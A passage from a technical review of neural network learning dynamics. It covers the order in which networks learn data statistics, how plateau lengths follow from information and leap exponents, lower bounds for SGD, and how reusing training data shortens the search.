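| Adversarial networks | The same, and higher orders approximately | About 1000 |
| Diffusion model | Higher orders more accurately | About 2000 |

The Gaussian period was real but lasted only about 50 steps. At 128 images per step, that is about an eighth of one pass through the 50,000 training images, and the full run made 200 passes.

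A two-layer network, a small and a deep convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image, all learned the statistics in the same order. So did a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The pretrained network is an important control because random initial weights average over many pixels, which alone might favour low-order statistics, whereas pretrained weights are large and strongly correlated. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, the two-layer network and the small convolutional network again matched their Gaussian counterparts early on, but the deeper networks departed from theirs very early in training.

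### Accuracy gained and then lost

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on synthetic ones throughout training. This directly shows which statistics a network depends on at each point, and it requires only one training run.

The first kind of test image has maximum entropy, meaning it is as random as possible given certain statistics of its class. If the mean and covariance are fixed and pixel values are unbounded, the maximum-entropy distribution is a Gaussian. The first-order version draws each pixel independently from its distribution within the class. A network that relies only on low-order statistics should classify these images correctly, even though most of them look like noise to a person.

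The second kind starts from a real image and edits its statistics to match those of another class. For classes with means $\mu_P,\mu_Q$ and covariances $\Sigma_P,\Sigma_Q$, the map

$$T(x)=A(x-\mu_P)+\mu_Q,\qquad A=\Sigma_P^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2}$$

gives class $P$ the mean and covariance of class $Q$ while moving the images as little as possible. An edited airplane still looks much like an airplane, so a network that calls it a truck must be using the edited statistics.

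On CIFAR10, ConvNeXt V2 networks assigned more than 40% of these edited images to the new class after 1024 steps, compared with 10% expected by chance. When the edit changed only the distribution of each pixel, the effect peaked at about 512 steps. Accuracy on the maximum-entropy images also peaked earlier, and at a lower value, for first-order images than for second-order ones. On some datasets, networks early in training were more accurate on the independent-pixel images than on real ones.

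The networks later lost this ability, and by the end of training their accuracy on the synthetic images was often below chance. The conjecture predicts this for the edited images, because they keep the higher-order structure of their original class, which the network now uses. The curves varied little with network size but differed between datasets. The decline was slight on MNIST, where a sample with the right means and covariances is already a recognizable digit. On photographs of house numbers, no network beat chance on first-order images, probably because colours and backgrounds vary so much that a pixel's average value reveals little about the digit.

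### Interaction order in text

The same idea applies to text, which consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). Each position can be represented by a vector with a one for the token that occurs there and zeros elsewhere. The product of two entries from different positions is one if both tokens occur at their positions and zero otherwise, so its average is the frequency of that pair. Belrose and colleagues prove in general that the moments of this representation are the frequencies of token combinations, and that two sources of text with the same frequencies up to order $k$ also have the same moments up to order $k$ after a network embeds the tokens.

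Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on random text that matched only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs in the training corpus. The loss on this text reached a minimum between steps 64 and 256 and then rose until about step 1024. Unlike in the image networks, it later fell again. They attribute this to the models learning to infer the statistics of a sequence from its earlier tokens. The test covers only some second-order statistics because it leaves out non-adjacent pairs.

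Counting longer combinations quickly becomes infeasible. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead control the interaction order, the largest number of tokens whose joint effect a model can represent. They use simplified attention layers whose attention weights do not depend on the input, and square the signal between layers. One layer predicts a missing token by adding up a separate contribution from each context token, so it captures only interactions between two tokens. Each further layer doubles the number of context tokens that can act together. Including the missing token, the maximum order for $n$ layers is $2^{n-1}+1$, so models with two, four and six layers reach orders 3, 9 and 33.

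Rende and colleagues fitted these models to real text and sampled clones from them. They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and tested it on the clones during training. The loss on the order-3 clone hardly changed after 10,000 steps. The loss on the order-9 clone stopped improving after about 30,000 steps, and the loss on the order-33 clone was still falling at 100,000. The same sequence appeared with Wikipedia text and in a two-layer model that predicts the next token.

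The evidence for the start of training is weaker. The loss curves on the clones overlapped for about 6000 steps, but the network spent the first 5000 of these on a plateau, where it had learned too little for its losses on the clones to differ. Rende and colleagues also sampled the clones by altering real sentences token by token, and they cannot rule out that the clones kept some correlations from those sentences.

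### Frequent patterns and spectral bias

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the evidence about learning order but question its interpretation. Networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and low-order statistics may happen to describe those patterns well because of nature or the way people collect data. In text, the order of a statistic is hard to separate from frequency, because a three-token combination can never be more frequent than the pairs it contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds evidence that frequency itself matters. Language models learn facts after a long plateau whose shape depends on how often the entities occur in the data.

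The single neuron is partial evidence against the frequency explanation. Its inputs are continuous and no class or pattern in them is rarer than another, yet it still learns the means first because its weights start small. This does not show that statistical order matters more than frequency in a language model. A better test would compare common three-token combinations with rare pairs, because the frequency explanation predicts that the network learns the three-token combinations first and the order explanation predicts the reverse.

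The second objection concerns spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions of the input before rapidly varying ones. Biderman and colleagues note that neither this bias nor the distributional bias is a straightforward generalization of the other, because spectral bias describes the function that the network computes and the distributional bias describes the distribution of the data. Evidence for spectral bias is therefore not evidence for the distributional bias. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) partly connects them. In image patches whose statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes of the Fourier coefficients determine the pairwise correlations, and only the phases carry information about higher-order correlations. Networks learned to use the amplitudes first and the phases later. This result supports the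 distributional bias but does not reduce it to spectral bias, because the frequencies are those of the inputs, not of the learned function.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias outside classification and language, in networks that learn to remove noise from images.

### Why learning order is not specialization

None of this evidence shows that hidden units take on different roles, because a single neuron goes through all the stages of the distributional bias with no other unit to differentiate from. Hidden units can also specialize when there are no higher cumulants to learn, as the soft committee machine does on Gaussian inputs.

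Learning in order of complexity does not require a plateau or a sudden drop either. In the next-token model of Rende and colleagues, the loss declined smoothly while the clones showed that the model was learning low-order interactions first. Plateaus appeared when they trained three of their simplified attention layers on artificial sequences with four-token interactions. The loss stalled at the level of the best two-token model, then at that of the best three-token model. During these stages, the last layer changed before the middle layer, and the middle layer before the first.

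A simplified calculation with two layers explains why. If the first layer's weights are zero, they stay zero. For Gaussian data, a little weight decay makes this state stable, but three-token correlations can make it unstable. The plateau therefore occurs because the first layer's weights are near zero, close to a saddle, and not because a group of units is identical. This is closer to the small-weights explanation than to specialization, although the network escapes the plateau through the higher-order statistics of the data.

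Training the image networks of the hidden manifold study on a Gaussian-mixture clone of the images would help show why the errors of wide and narrow networks first fell together. If the errors still separate on the clone, the separation does not need higher-order statistics. If they separate only on the real images, it does, and a Gaussian theory of specialization cannot fully explain it.

### Finding the end of the Gaussian period

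A clone can date the moment when a Gaussian description stops working for a particular network and dataset:

1. **Build the clone.** Estimate the mean and covariance of each class, and sample from the corresponding Gaussians. With few examples per class the covariance estimate is noisy, so Belrose and colleagues shrank it towards a simpler matrix. Samples should also respect the range of valid pixel values, because a network could otherwise learn to recognize the clone by its impossible pixels.
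2. **Train on both.** Start two networks from the same initial weights, train one on the real data and one on the clone with the same settings, and test both on real data.
3. **Measure the ordinary variation.** Repeat the real-data run with several different orderings of the examples. The Gaussian period ends when the gap between real and cloned training exceeds this variation and stays above it.
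4. **Compare this step with the sudden change.** If the gap opens at step 400, a drop at step 300 falls within the Gaussian period. For a drop at step 5000, a theory that knows only means and covariances is incomplete.

Agreement between two networks is informative only once their accuracy is above chance, because networks that have learned nothing also agree. Two networks can also reach the same accuracy with different weights, so a test of specialization theory should compare the overlaps between units in the two runs as well as the error.

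For a run that has already finished, testing saved checkpoints on the clone takes less compute than training a new network on it. If accuracy on the clone rises and then falls, the drop marks when the network began to depend on structure missing from the clone. This can happen after the step at which a network trained on the clone falls behind one trained on the original data, because a network can benefit from higher-order statistics before it relies on them.

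Means and covariances take little computation to match. Belrose and colleagues generated 200,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels with matching means and covariances in about a minute on one graphics processor. Matching third-order statistics as well took 36 hours, and storing those statistics in full would have required nearly eight terabytes. For images, an experimenter can therefore date the end of the Gaussian period precisely, but has to rely on generative models to learn which higher orders the network uses next.

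## Predicting how long a plateau lasts from the target function

Some targets give a network almost no signal at the start of training because their labels depend on the inputs only through high-order statistics. If such a target depends on only a few directions of the input, theorists can estimate from its formula how long the resulting plateau will last. For a network with 1000 inputs, the estimate ranges from about a thousand steps to more than a billion, depending on the target. During this plateau the student has not yet found the directions that matter, so the plateau ends for a different reason than the symmetric plateau does.

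### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

Hermite polynomials split a function of a Gaussian variable $z$ into parts of different order. After the constant $h_0=1$, the first few are

$$h_1(z)=z,\qquad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3(z)=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

The average of $h_jh_l$ over $z$ is one if $j=l$ and zero otherwise. A function $f$ therefore has a unique expansion $f=\sum_jc_jh_j$, with coefficients $c_j=\langle fh_j\rangle$. $c_1$ measures the linear part of $f$, $c_2$ measures the quadratic part left after removing the constant and linear parts, and so on.

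The information exponent $k$ is the order of the first nonzero Hermite coefficient after the constant. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced it for targets that depend on one direction of the input. ReLU and the sigmoid have exponent 1. The functions $z^2$ and $|z|$ have exponent 2, because a function that is symmetric around zero has no linear part. Subtracting $3z$ from $z^3$ raises the exponent from 1 to 3, because $z^3=\sqrt6\,h_3+3h_1$ and the subtraction removes the $h_1$ term.

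### The search phase

Let the teacher be $f(v\cdot x)$ and the student a single unit $f(w\cdot x)$, where $v$ and $w$ have length one and $x$ has $d$ independent Gaussian components ($d$ is the $N$ of the soft committee machine). Their overlap is $m=w\cdot v$. For two Gaussian activations with correlation $m$, the average of $h_j(w\cdot x)\,h_l(v\cdot x)$ is $m^j$ if $j=l$ and zero otherwise, so the error depends only on the overlap:

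$$\epsilon_g(m)=\sum_jc_j^2\,(1-m^j).$$

A random start gives an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ (0.03 for $d=1000$), because the squares of the $d$ components of $w$ add up to one. If each example moves the weights by a step of size $\delta/d$, where $\delta$ is the learning rate, the overlap changes on average by

$$m\;\to\;m+\frac{\delta}{d}\,k\,c_k^2\,m^{k-1}$$

while $m$ is small. The signal is thus a power of an overlap that is itself tiny, and the exponent sets the power.

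- For $k=1$ the push does not depend on the overlap, and $m$ reaches order one after about $d/\delta$ steps.
- For $k=2$ the push is proportional to the overlap, which therefore grows exponentially. Growing from $1/\sqrt d$ to order one takes a number of steps proportional to $(d/\delta)\log d$.
- For $k\ge3$ the push is so weak at the start that nearly all the time passes while $m$ is still close to its initial value. The equation gives a waiting time proportional to $(d/\delta)\,m_0^{-(k-2)}$, where $m_0$ is the initial overlap. That is $d^{k/2}/\delta$.

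For $k=3$ and $d=1000$, the formula $T=d^{k/2}/\delta$ would give about 32,000 steps at a learning rate of one, but noise makes the plateau longer. Each example moves the overlap by a random amount of order $\delta/d$, and over $T$ steps these moves add up to about $\delta\sqrt T/d$. They hide the signal unless their total stays below the initial overlap $1/\sqrt d$, which requires $\delta\lesssim\sqrt{d/T}$. Substituting the largest such learning rate into the formula gives $T=d^{k-1}$.

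| Exponent | Example | Steps needed | For $d=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, $z^3$ | $d$ | 1000 |
| 2 | $z^2$, $\lvert z\rvert$ | $d\log d$ | 7000 |
| 3 | $z^3-3z$ | $d^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | $d^3$ | 1,000,000,000 |

These estimates are orders of magnitude and leave out constants. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the student succeeds if the number of examples exceeds the estimate by certain logarithmic factors, and fails if there are far fewer examples. Their proof assumes that the student rescales its weights to length one after every step and starts with a positive overlap. For odd exponents, a negative overlap first drifts back towards zero.

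They call the stretch before the overlap reaches order one the search phase, and the rest of training the descent phase. For exponents of 2 or more, the search uses almost all of the data. They say the descent takes a number of steps proportional to $d$. If the learning rate stays at the small value that the search needs, the simplified equation gives a longer descent, about 32,000 steps for $k=3$ and $d=1000$, but this is still only 3% of the run. On a plot of the whole run, the loss would look flat and then fall abruptly.

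In simulations with $d=3000$, Ben Arous and colleagues gave the student 100 examples per input dimension for $z^2$ and 30,000 for $z^3-3z$. Runs from random starts differed widely in when they escaped the plateau. Runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 needed at most 500 examples per input dimension for either target and closely followed the noiseless equation. The length of the plateau therefore depends on the starting point as well as the target.

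The plateau's length also depends on the student's activation function. If the student uses $g$ instead of $f$, each $c_j^2$ in the signal becomes the product of the two functions' order-$j$ coefficients, and the first order at which both are nonzero replaces the exponent. If that first nonzero product is negative, the student does not find the direction in any number of steps polynomial in $d$. Because erf is odd, its even coefficients are zero, so a soft committee machine with erf units and no bias terms gets no signal from a target such as $z^2$.

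### Several directions and the staircase

Many targets depend on several directions, and learning one of them can make the next easier to find. Take inputs that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and compare three targets:

| Target | New inputs at each jump | Leap complexity | Steps needed, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | $d$ |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1, 2 | 2 | $d$ |
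| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 3 | $d^2$ |

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, write the target as a sum of products of inputs and order the products so that the largest number of new inputs any one product adds is as small as possible. They call that number the leap complexity. With Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the plain inputs and each input counts as many times as the order of its polynomial, so $h_k(x_1)$ alone has leap complexity $k$.

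Suppose a hidden unit starts with weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ of about $1/\sqrt d$ on the relevant inputs. While the network's output is small, each product term in the target changes a weight at a rate proportional to the product of the unit's weights on the other inputs in that term, so learning one input can speed up learning another. For the target $x_1x_2x_3$, $w_3$ grows at a rate proportional to $w_1w_2$, which is about 0.001 for $d=1000$. The other two weights grow just as slowly, so all three have to grow together from near zero.

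Adding the term $x_1$ to the target gives $w_1$ a constant push, so it reaches order one after about $d$ steps. The push on $w_3$ is then proportional to $w_2$, and the push on $w_2$ is proportional to $w_3$. These pushes are initially about 0.03 instead of 0.001, and the two weights grow exponentially, as the overlap does for exponent 2. If the target also contains $x_1x_2$, then $w_2$ gets a constant push once $w_1$ is large, and $w_3$ gets one once $w_2$ is large.

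The loss curves should differ accordingly. Each term has variance one, so a student that outputs zero has an error of 1 on $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$. The error falls to 0.5 once the student has learned $x_1$, stays there while it searches for the other two inputs, and then falls to zero. On $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the error stays at 0.5 until its only drop, a curve that the textbook symmetric plateau cannot produce.

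Abbe and colleagues trained networks on longer versions of these targets. With $d=100$ inputs and a target whose successive terms added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs, the loss fell in stages, with successive plateaus lasting roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps. In five-layer networks, the plateaus for a leap-3 target became more pronounced as the number of inputs rose from 50 to 400. A two-layer network trained on $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ with 50 inputs found the relevant inputs in under 5000 steps and showed no plateau.

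In a similar run with Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network found the three relevant inputs quickly but then struggled to fit the products, and a five-layer network did better. Leap complexity measures how long a network takes to find the relevant inputs, so it cannot predict this later slowdown.

### Proof and conjecture

The general claim is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues propose that a fully connected network of reasonable size, trained by ordinary one-pass stochastic gradient descent on squared loss, needs about $d^{\max(L-1,1)}$ steps for a target of leap complexity $L$, up to logarithmic factors and apart from a negligible set of exceptional targets. The proofs cover less:

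- **Leap 1.** Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied very wide two-layer networks on $\pm1$ inputs. They proved that a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough only if the leap complexity is 1. This condition is nearly sufficient, but some symmetric targets satisfy it and still fail. Any linear method on fixed features needs about $d^3$ examples for $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, just as it does for $x_1x_2x_3$.
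- **Larger leaps.** The 2023 proof covers two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs, with training modified in two ways. The first layer trains before the second, and a projection keeps its weights bounded. The target must be a nested sum of products, each of which adds at least two to the order, so the theorem does not cover $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, whose first term adds only one.
- **The length of each plateau.** With a constant learning rate, the proof gives the right total time but not the time for each stage. The individual times follow only if the learning rate changes between stages and each jump is larger than the one before. For jumps that get smaller, the staircase remains unproved.

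There are proofs for the first and third targets in the table, each in its own idealized setting. For the second, the 2022 result shows that a number of examples proportional to $d$ is not enough, which is consistent with a waiting time of $d\log d$ but does not prove it.

### How the search differs from the symmetric plateau

During the search, a unit's weights still point almost entirely in irrelevant directions, but on the symmetric plateau the units already have a relevant direction in common.

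| | Search phase | Symmetric plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a unit's squared weight in the relevant subspace | About $p/d$ for $p$ directions (0.3% for 3 of 1000) | Near 100% |
| What the student lacks | The direction itself | A difference between the units |
| Examples needed to escape | $d\log d$, or $d^{k-1}$ for $k\ge3$ | $d\log d$ |
| What shortens it | A larger initial overlap with the target's directions | A larger initial difference between the units |

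The share of squared weight in the relevant subspace is the quantity to measure. If the target is unknown, the main directions of the trained network's first layer can be used in place of that subspace, but this carries the same risk of circularity as any reference taken from the end of training.

The two plateaus are still related. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, analysed a teacher and a student with two ReLU units each, trained on the exact average loss with infinitely small steps. The sum of the two teacher vectors has leap 1, and their difference has leap 2. From a small initialization, the student follows the same path as the two-unit soft committee machine. It first moves towards a saddle along the sum, and then its units separate along the difference. For a suitably structured initialization, they proved that the time to escape the saddle grows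 at most logarithmically with $d$. The same holds for erf units, whose third-order Hermite term couples the sum of the teacher vectors to the square of the difference. The symmetric plateau is thus a leap-2 plateau, which explains why its length contains the logarithm of $d$.

But leap complexity does not explain why the units separate. Many proofs about the search replace the squared loss with the correlation loss, $-f^*(x)f(x)$, where $f^*$ is the target and $f$ the network's output. This loss leaves out the interaction between student units. Li and colleagues proved that for two teacher vectors less than about 127.5 degrees apart, the correlation loss over weight vectors of length one is lowest when every student unit points along the sum of the teacher vectors. Under this loss, the units gather there and nothing separates them. They specialize only because the squared loss penalizes them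 for duplicating each other's output. At wider angles, the sum is not even a local minimum, so the units might separate without sharing a direction first.

The lowest order can also be a poor predictor of how long a plateau lasts when a target has many directions. Ren and Lee (2025), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, studied sums of $P$ identical functions of orthogonal directions, each with a second-order term and further terms from order $L\ge3$ upwards. From the second-order term, the student can learn only the subspace that the directions span, because a sum of squares stays the same when the directions rotate within it. The higher-order terms then let it separate the individual directions. The student needs about $dP^{L-1}$ examples, instead of the $Pd^{L-1}$ it would need if it learned from the higher-order terms alone. With $d=1000$, $P=10$ and $L=4$, that is about a million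 examples instead of ten billion. If the target has only the second-order term, there are no individual directions to find, and a student can fit it without specializing.

### Batch size

Training in batches of fresh examples lets the search finish in fewer steps, but it takes the same total number of examples. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Online Learning and Information Exponents* for a single student unit and one target direction, and simulations suggest it carries over to more units and directions. Up to a batch size of about $d^{k/2}$, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the batch size, and the total number of examples stays at $d^{k-1}$. This requires raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

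For $k=3$ and $d=1000$, the limit is about 32,000 examples per batch, which reduces a million steps to about 32. Training with a batch ten times larger still takes about 32 steps, so it uses ten times as many examples. Above the limit, the part of the gradient that comes from the network's own output dominates. Arnaboldi and colleagues showed that the correlation loss, which leaves this part out, allows batches of almost $d^{k-1}$ examples without increasing the total number of examples. It is therefore best to compare plateaus across batch sizes by plotting the loss against the number of examples, and to check whether the learning rate also changed.

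### Lower bounds for standard SGD

Until recently, the evidence that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) cannot do better was indirect. Ben Arous and colleagues had proved their lower bound only for small learning rates and weights kept at length one. The 2023 leap paper derived its lower bounds from a model in which the learner sees noisy averages instead of individual examples, and the noise can be as unhelpful as possible. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that such models can greatly overestimate the number of steps SGD needs. For example, if the target is one of $d$ inputs, SGD on a certain sparsely connected network identifies that input in about $\log d$ steps, while the noisy-average model predicts a number polynomial in $d$.

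They therefore analysed SGD directly, one example at a time and without any constraint on the weights. Each update adds a multiple of the current input to the weights. While the signal is weak, the weights follow something close to a random walk, which in $d$ dimensions keeps an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with any fixed direction. They proved that SGD needs about $d^{\max(k-1,1)}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For $k=3$ and $d=1000$, the result allows learning rates roughly a thousand times larger than the earlier bound.

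The bound covers two-layer networks with a width polynomial in $d$. For deep networks, it assumes that the width is much smaller than $d$ and that rare large gradients do not dominate training, which the paper considers plausible but does not prove. The explicit exponents assume the correlation loss, so the bound applies to the search for directions but not to what happens once the units interact.

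The bound applies to plain one-pass SGD, and other algorithms can beat it. Smoothing the loss landscape reduces the count to about $d^{k/2}$, according to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026). Reusing examples or transforming the labels can help even more. The relevant quantity is then the generative exponent, which *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives as 1 or 2 for every polynomial.

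### Inputs that are not isotropic

The exponents depend on both the target and the input distribution. If each input is still $+1$ or $-1$ but has a mean of 0.5, we can write $x_i=0.5+z_i$, and the product $x_1x_2x_3$ then contains the linear part $0.25\,(z_1+z_2+z_3)$. The change in mean turns a leap-3 target into a leap-1 target without changing its formula.

Unequal input variances change how strongly a random unit initially correlates with the teacher. If the input has variance 100 along the target direction and variance one along the others, a random unit with a weight of 0.03 on that direction has an activation that correlates with the teacher's at about 0.3 instead of 0.03, so much of the search is over before training begins. This fits the fast escape that Braun and colleagues found in phase retrieval with a power-law spectrum. A target along a low-variance direction should lengthen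 the search.

The general form of Barzilai and Shamir's bound holds for many non-Gaussian inputs, including uniform inputs on a cube or a sphere, but they worked out the exponents only for Gaussian ones. The 2023 leap paper leaves inputs with unequal variances to future work. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the information exponent is no longer informative about the performance of SGD when the learner's own choices determine the inputs.

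### Using the exponents when the target is unknown

The low orders are easy to check on a real dataset. For order one, the check is the length of $\langle yx\rangle$, computed after centring and whitening the inputs and scaling the labels to variance one. With $n$ examples, labels unrelated to the inputs would give a length of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, or 0.1 for $d=1000$ and $n=100{,}000$. A value well above that means there is a linear signal, so the network should not begin with a long search. For order two, the corresponding check uses the largest eigenvalues of $\langle y\,(xx^\top-I)\rangle$. The order-three tensor has about 170 million distinct entries for $d=1000$, so estimating them all is rarely practical.

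Most classification tasks will pass the first check because their classes have different means. Barzilai and Shamir also remark that most functions have an exponent of at most 2. A long search is therefore more likely in artificial tasks such as parity, where the label is a product of $\pm1$ inputs, or in the middle of training, when the network still lacks a part of the target that needs several new inputs at once. The checks above can detect a jump in the middle of training only if the experimenter first subtracts from the labels what the network has already learned.

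A nonzero coefficient can also be too small to matter. Take $f=0.01\,h_1+h_3$, whose exponent is formally 1. At a random start with $d=1000$, the linear term contributes 0.0001 to the push on the overlap, and the cubic term contributes $3m^2$, or about 0.003. The student therefore behaves as if the exponent were 3. The linear term is larger only when $d$ exceeds about 30,000. The exponent describes behavior at very large $d$, and for a given network the size of the coefficients matters as much as their order.

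If a plateau appears, how its length changes with $d$ is more informative than the length itself. An experimenter can append irrelevant random inputs to the data, retune the learning rate and measure the number of examples before the drop. Doubling $d$ should multiply that number by roughly 2 for exponent 1, 2.2 for exponent 2 and 4 for exponent 3. A factor near 4 would be strong evidence for a search and against the symmetric plateau, whose length grows only as $d\log d$. A factor near 2.2 is consistent with both, and the experimenter then has to distinguish them by measuring the share of the units' weight that lies in the relevant subspace.

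## Correcting the prediction when training data are reused

The plateau lengths calculated so far assume that every example is new. A new example is independent of the current weights, so the error on it just before the update equals, on average, the test error, and the training and test curves coincide. Ordinary training goes through the same dataset many times, and from the second pass onwards the weights depend on each example. Reusing examples can greatly shorten the search for the target's directions, but it also lets the network fit labels without learning anything about the target.

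### What a second step on the same example adds

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues isolated the effect in *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) by slightly modifying one-pass SGD. For each new example, their algorithm takes a provisional step, recomputes the gradient on the same example at the provisional weights, and applies that second gradient to the original weights.

Let the student be a single unit $g(w\cdot x)$ with the correlation loss, and write $s=w\cdot x$. A provisional step of size $\rho/d$ gives

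$$\tilde w=w+\frac{\rho}{d}\,y\,g'(s)\,x,\qquad \tilde w\cdot x=s+\rho\,y\,g'(s)\,\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}\approx s+\rho\,y\,g'(s).$$

The squared length of $x$ is about $d$, which cancels the factor $1/d$, so the activation on this example shifts by an amount of order one that depends on its label. Elsewhere the step is almost invisible. For $d=1000$ it changes the activation on a fresh example by about $0.03\rho$ and the overlap with the teacher by about $0.001\rho$. The second gradient is

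$$y\,g'\big(s+\rho\,y\,g'(s)\big)\,x=\Big[y\,g'(s)+\rho\,y^2g'(s)\,g''(s)+\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\,y^3g'(s)^2g'''(s)+\dots\Big]x .$$

Plain one-pass SGD has only the first term, which is linear in the label. The other terms contain the square and cube of the label, and each power of the target has its own information exponent. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can reach.

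The target $y=z^3-3z$, with $z=v\cdot x$, has information exponent 3, but its powers have lower ones:

- **Label:** $\langle yz\rangle=0$ and $\langle y(z^2-1)\rangle=0$, so the exponent is 3 and the push on a small overlap $m$ is proportional to $m^2$.
- **Square:** $\langle y^2(z^2-1)\rangle=36$, so the exponent is 2 and the push is proportional to $m$.
- **Cube:** $\langle y^3z\rangle=324$, so the exponent is 1 and the push does not depend on $m$.

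The generative exponent is therefore 1. Transforming the labels helps because a large label determines the sign of $z$. Since $y-2=(z-2)(z+1)^2$, a label exceeds 2 only when $z$ does. The 4.6% of inputs with $|z|>2$ contribute 0.86 to the average of $yz$, and the rest contribute −0.86. Cubing the labels gives the large ones more weight, so the two contributions no longer cancel.

### How much repetition saves

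Arnaboldi and colleagues compared the two algorithms on targets with Gaussian inputs.

| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | One-pass SGD | With repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 1 | $d^2$ | $d$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 2 | $d^2$ | $d\log d$ |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | 2 | $d^3$ | $d\log d$ |
| $\mathrm{sign}(x_1x_2x_3)$ | 3 | 3 | $d^2$ | No comparable saving |

For $x_1x_2x_3$ and $d=1000$, reusing data reduces the predicted number of steps from a million to about 7000. The theorem guarantees only $d(\log d)^2$ steps for generative exponent 2, which is about 48,000 ignoring constant factors. It covers every polynomial target, because the generative exponent of a polynomial is at most 2. If the polynomial depends on a single direction, its generative exponent is 1 unless the polynomial is even.

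The product $x_1x_2x_3$ cannot reach exponent 1. Flipping the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ together leaves the label unchanged, so any function of the label has zero correlation with $x_1$. If the label is instead the sign of the product, the second-order signal disappears too. Any function of a label with only two values is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so no transformation can lower the exponent. Reusing data therefore helps least on parity tasks, where a long search is most likely.

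A staircase can still help with them. When Arnaboldi and colleagues added a quadratic term in $x_1$ to the sign target, the repeating algorithm found $x_1$ in about $d\log d$ steps and the other two inputs in about $d\log d$ more.

### The symmetric plateau survives reuse

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues had shown the effect shortly before in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), using a fixed batch whose size is proportional to $d$. With 5000 input dimensions and 15,000 examples, two steps of gradient descent on the whole batch gave the weights a clear overlap with the direction of $z^3-3z$, while one-pass training produced no such overlap. They call the change in the training activations during the first step "hidden progress", because the weights do not yet overlap with the teacher.

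They also tested a committee machine with two teacher units, which matters more for specialization. Both kinds of training learned the sum of the teacher vectors, but neither learned their difference in any finite number of steps. Symmetry is again the reason. Exchanging the teacher units leaves every label unchanged but reverses the difference direction, so no function of the label correlates linearly with that direction. Reuse can shorten a search that would otherwise take $d^2$ or $d^3$ examples, but a symmetric plateau already takes only about $d\log d$, and the exchange symmetry prevents reuse from removing the logarithm.

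### The learning-rate threshold

The powers of the label in the second gradient come with powers of $\rho$, so a small provisional step suppresses them. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, calculated the consequence. If the $j$th power of the target has information exponent $k_j$, the number of examples is, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest over $j$ of

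$$\rho^{-2(j-1)}\,d^{\max(k_j-1,\,1)} .$$

For $z^3-3z$, the candidates for the number of examples needed are $d^2$, $d/\rho^2$ and $d/\rho^4$. Below $\rho\approx1/\sqrt d$, repetition does not reduce this number. For $d=1000$, that threshold is about 0.03, and below it the search takes about a million examples. It takes about 100,000 at $\rho=0.1$ and about 1000 at $\rho=1$. As $\rho$ increases, the number of examples stays constant up to the threshold and then falls smoothly.

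Plain one-pass SGD has no such threshold, because its update is linear in the label at every learning rate. Tsiolis and colleagues found one in alternating SGD, a modified algorithm that also draws each example once. It updates the output weight first, then uses the new value to update the hidden weights on the same example, which introduces the square of the label. Ordinary backpropagation computes both updates from the old weights, so the squared label does not appear. For $z^3-3z$, the threshold for the output layer's learning rate in alternating SGD is again about $1/\sqrt d$.

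Tsiolis and colleagues also point to an unresolved puzzle about training on a fixed dataset. Gradient flow then reuses every example at every moment, yet the best available guarantees for it still depend on the information exponent. Those guarantees are upper bounds, so gradient flow may be faster than anyone has proved.

### Several directions and the generative leap

When there are several directions to learn, a learner can use the ones it has already found to find the others. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, formalize this by adding the input's coordinates along the known directions to the label. At each stage, they look for the lowest order at which some function of this enlarged label correlates with the rest of the input. The generative leap $k^*$ is the largest such order over all stages, and it never exceeds the corresponding leap for untransformed labels.

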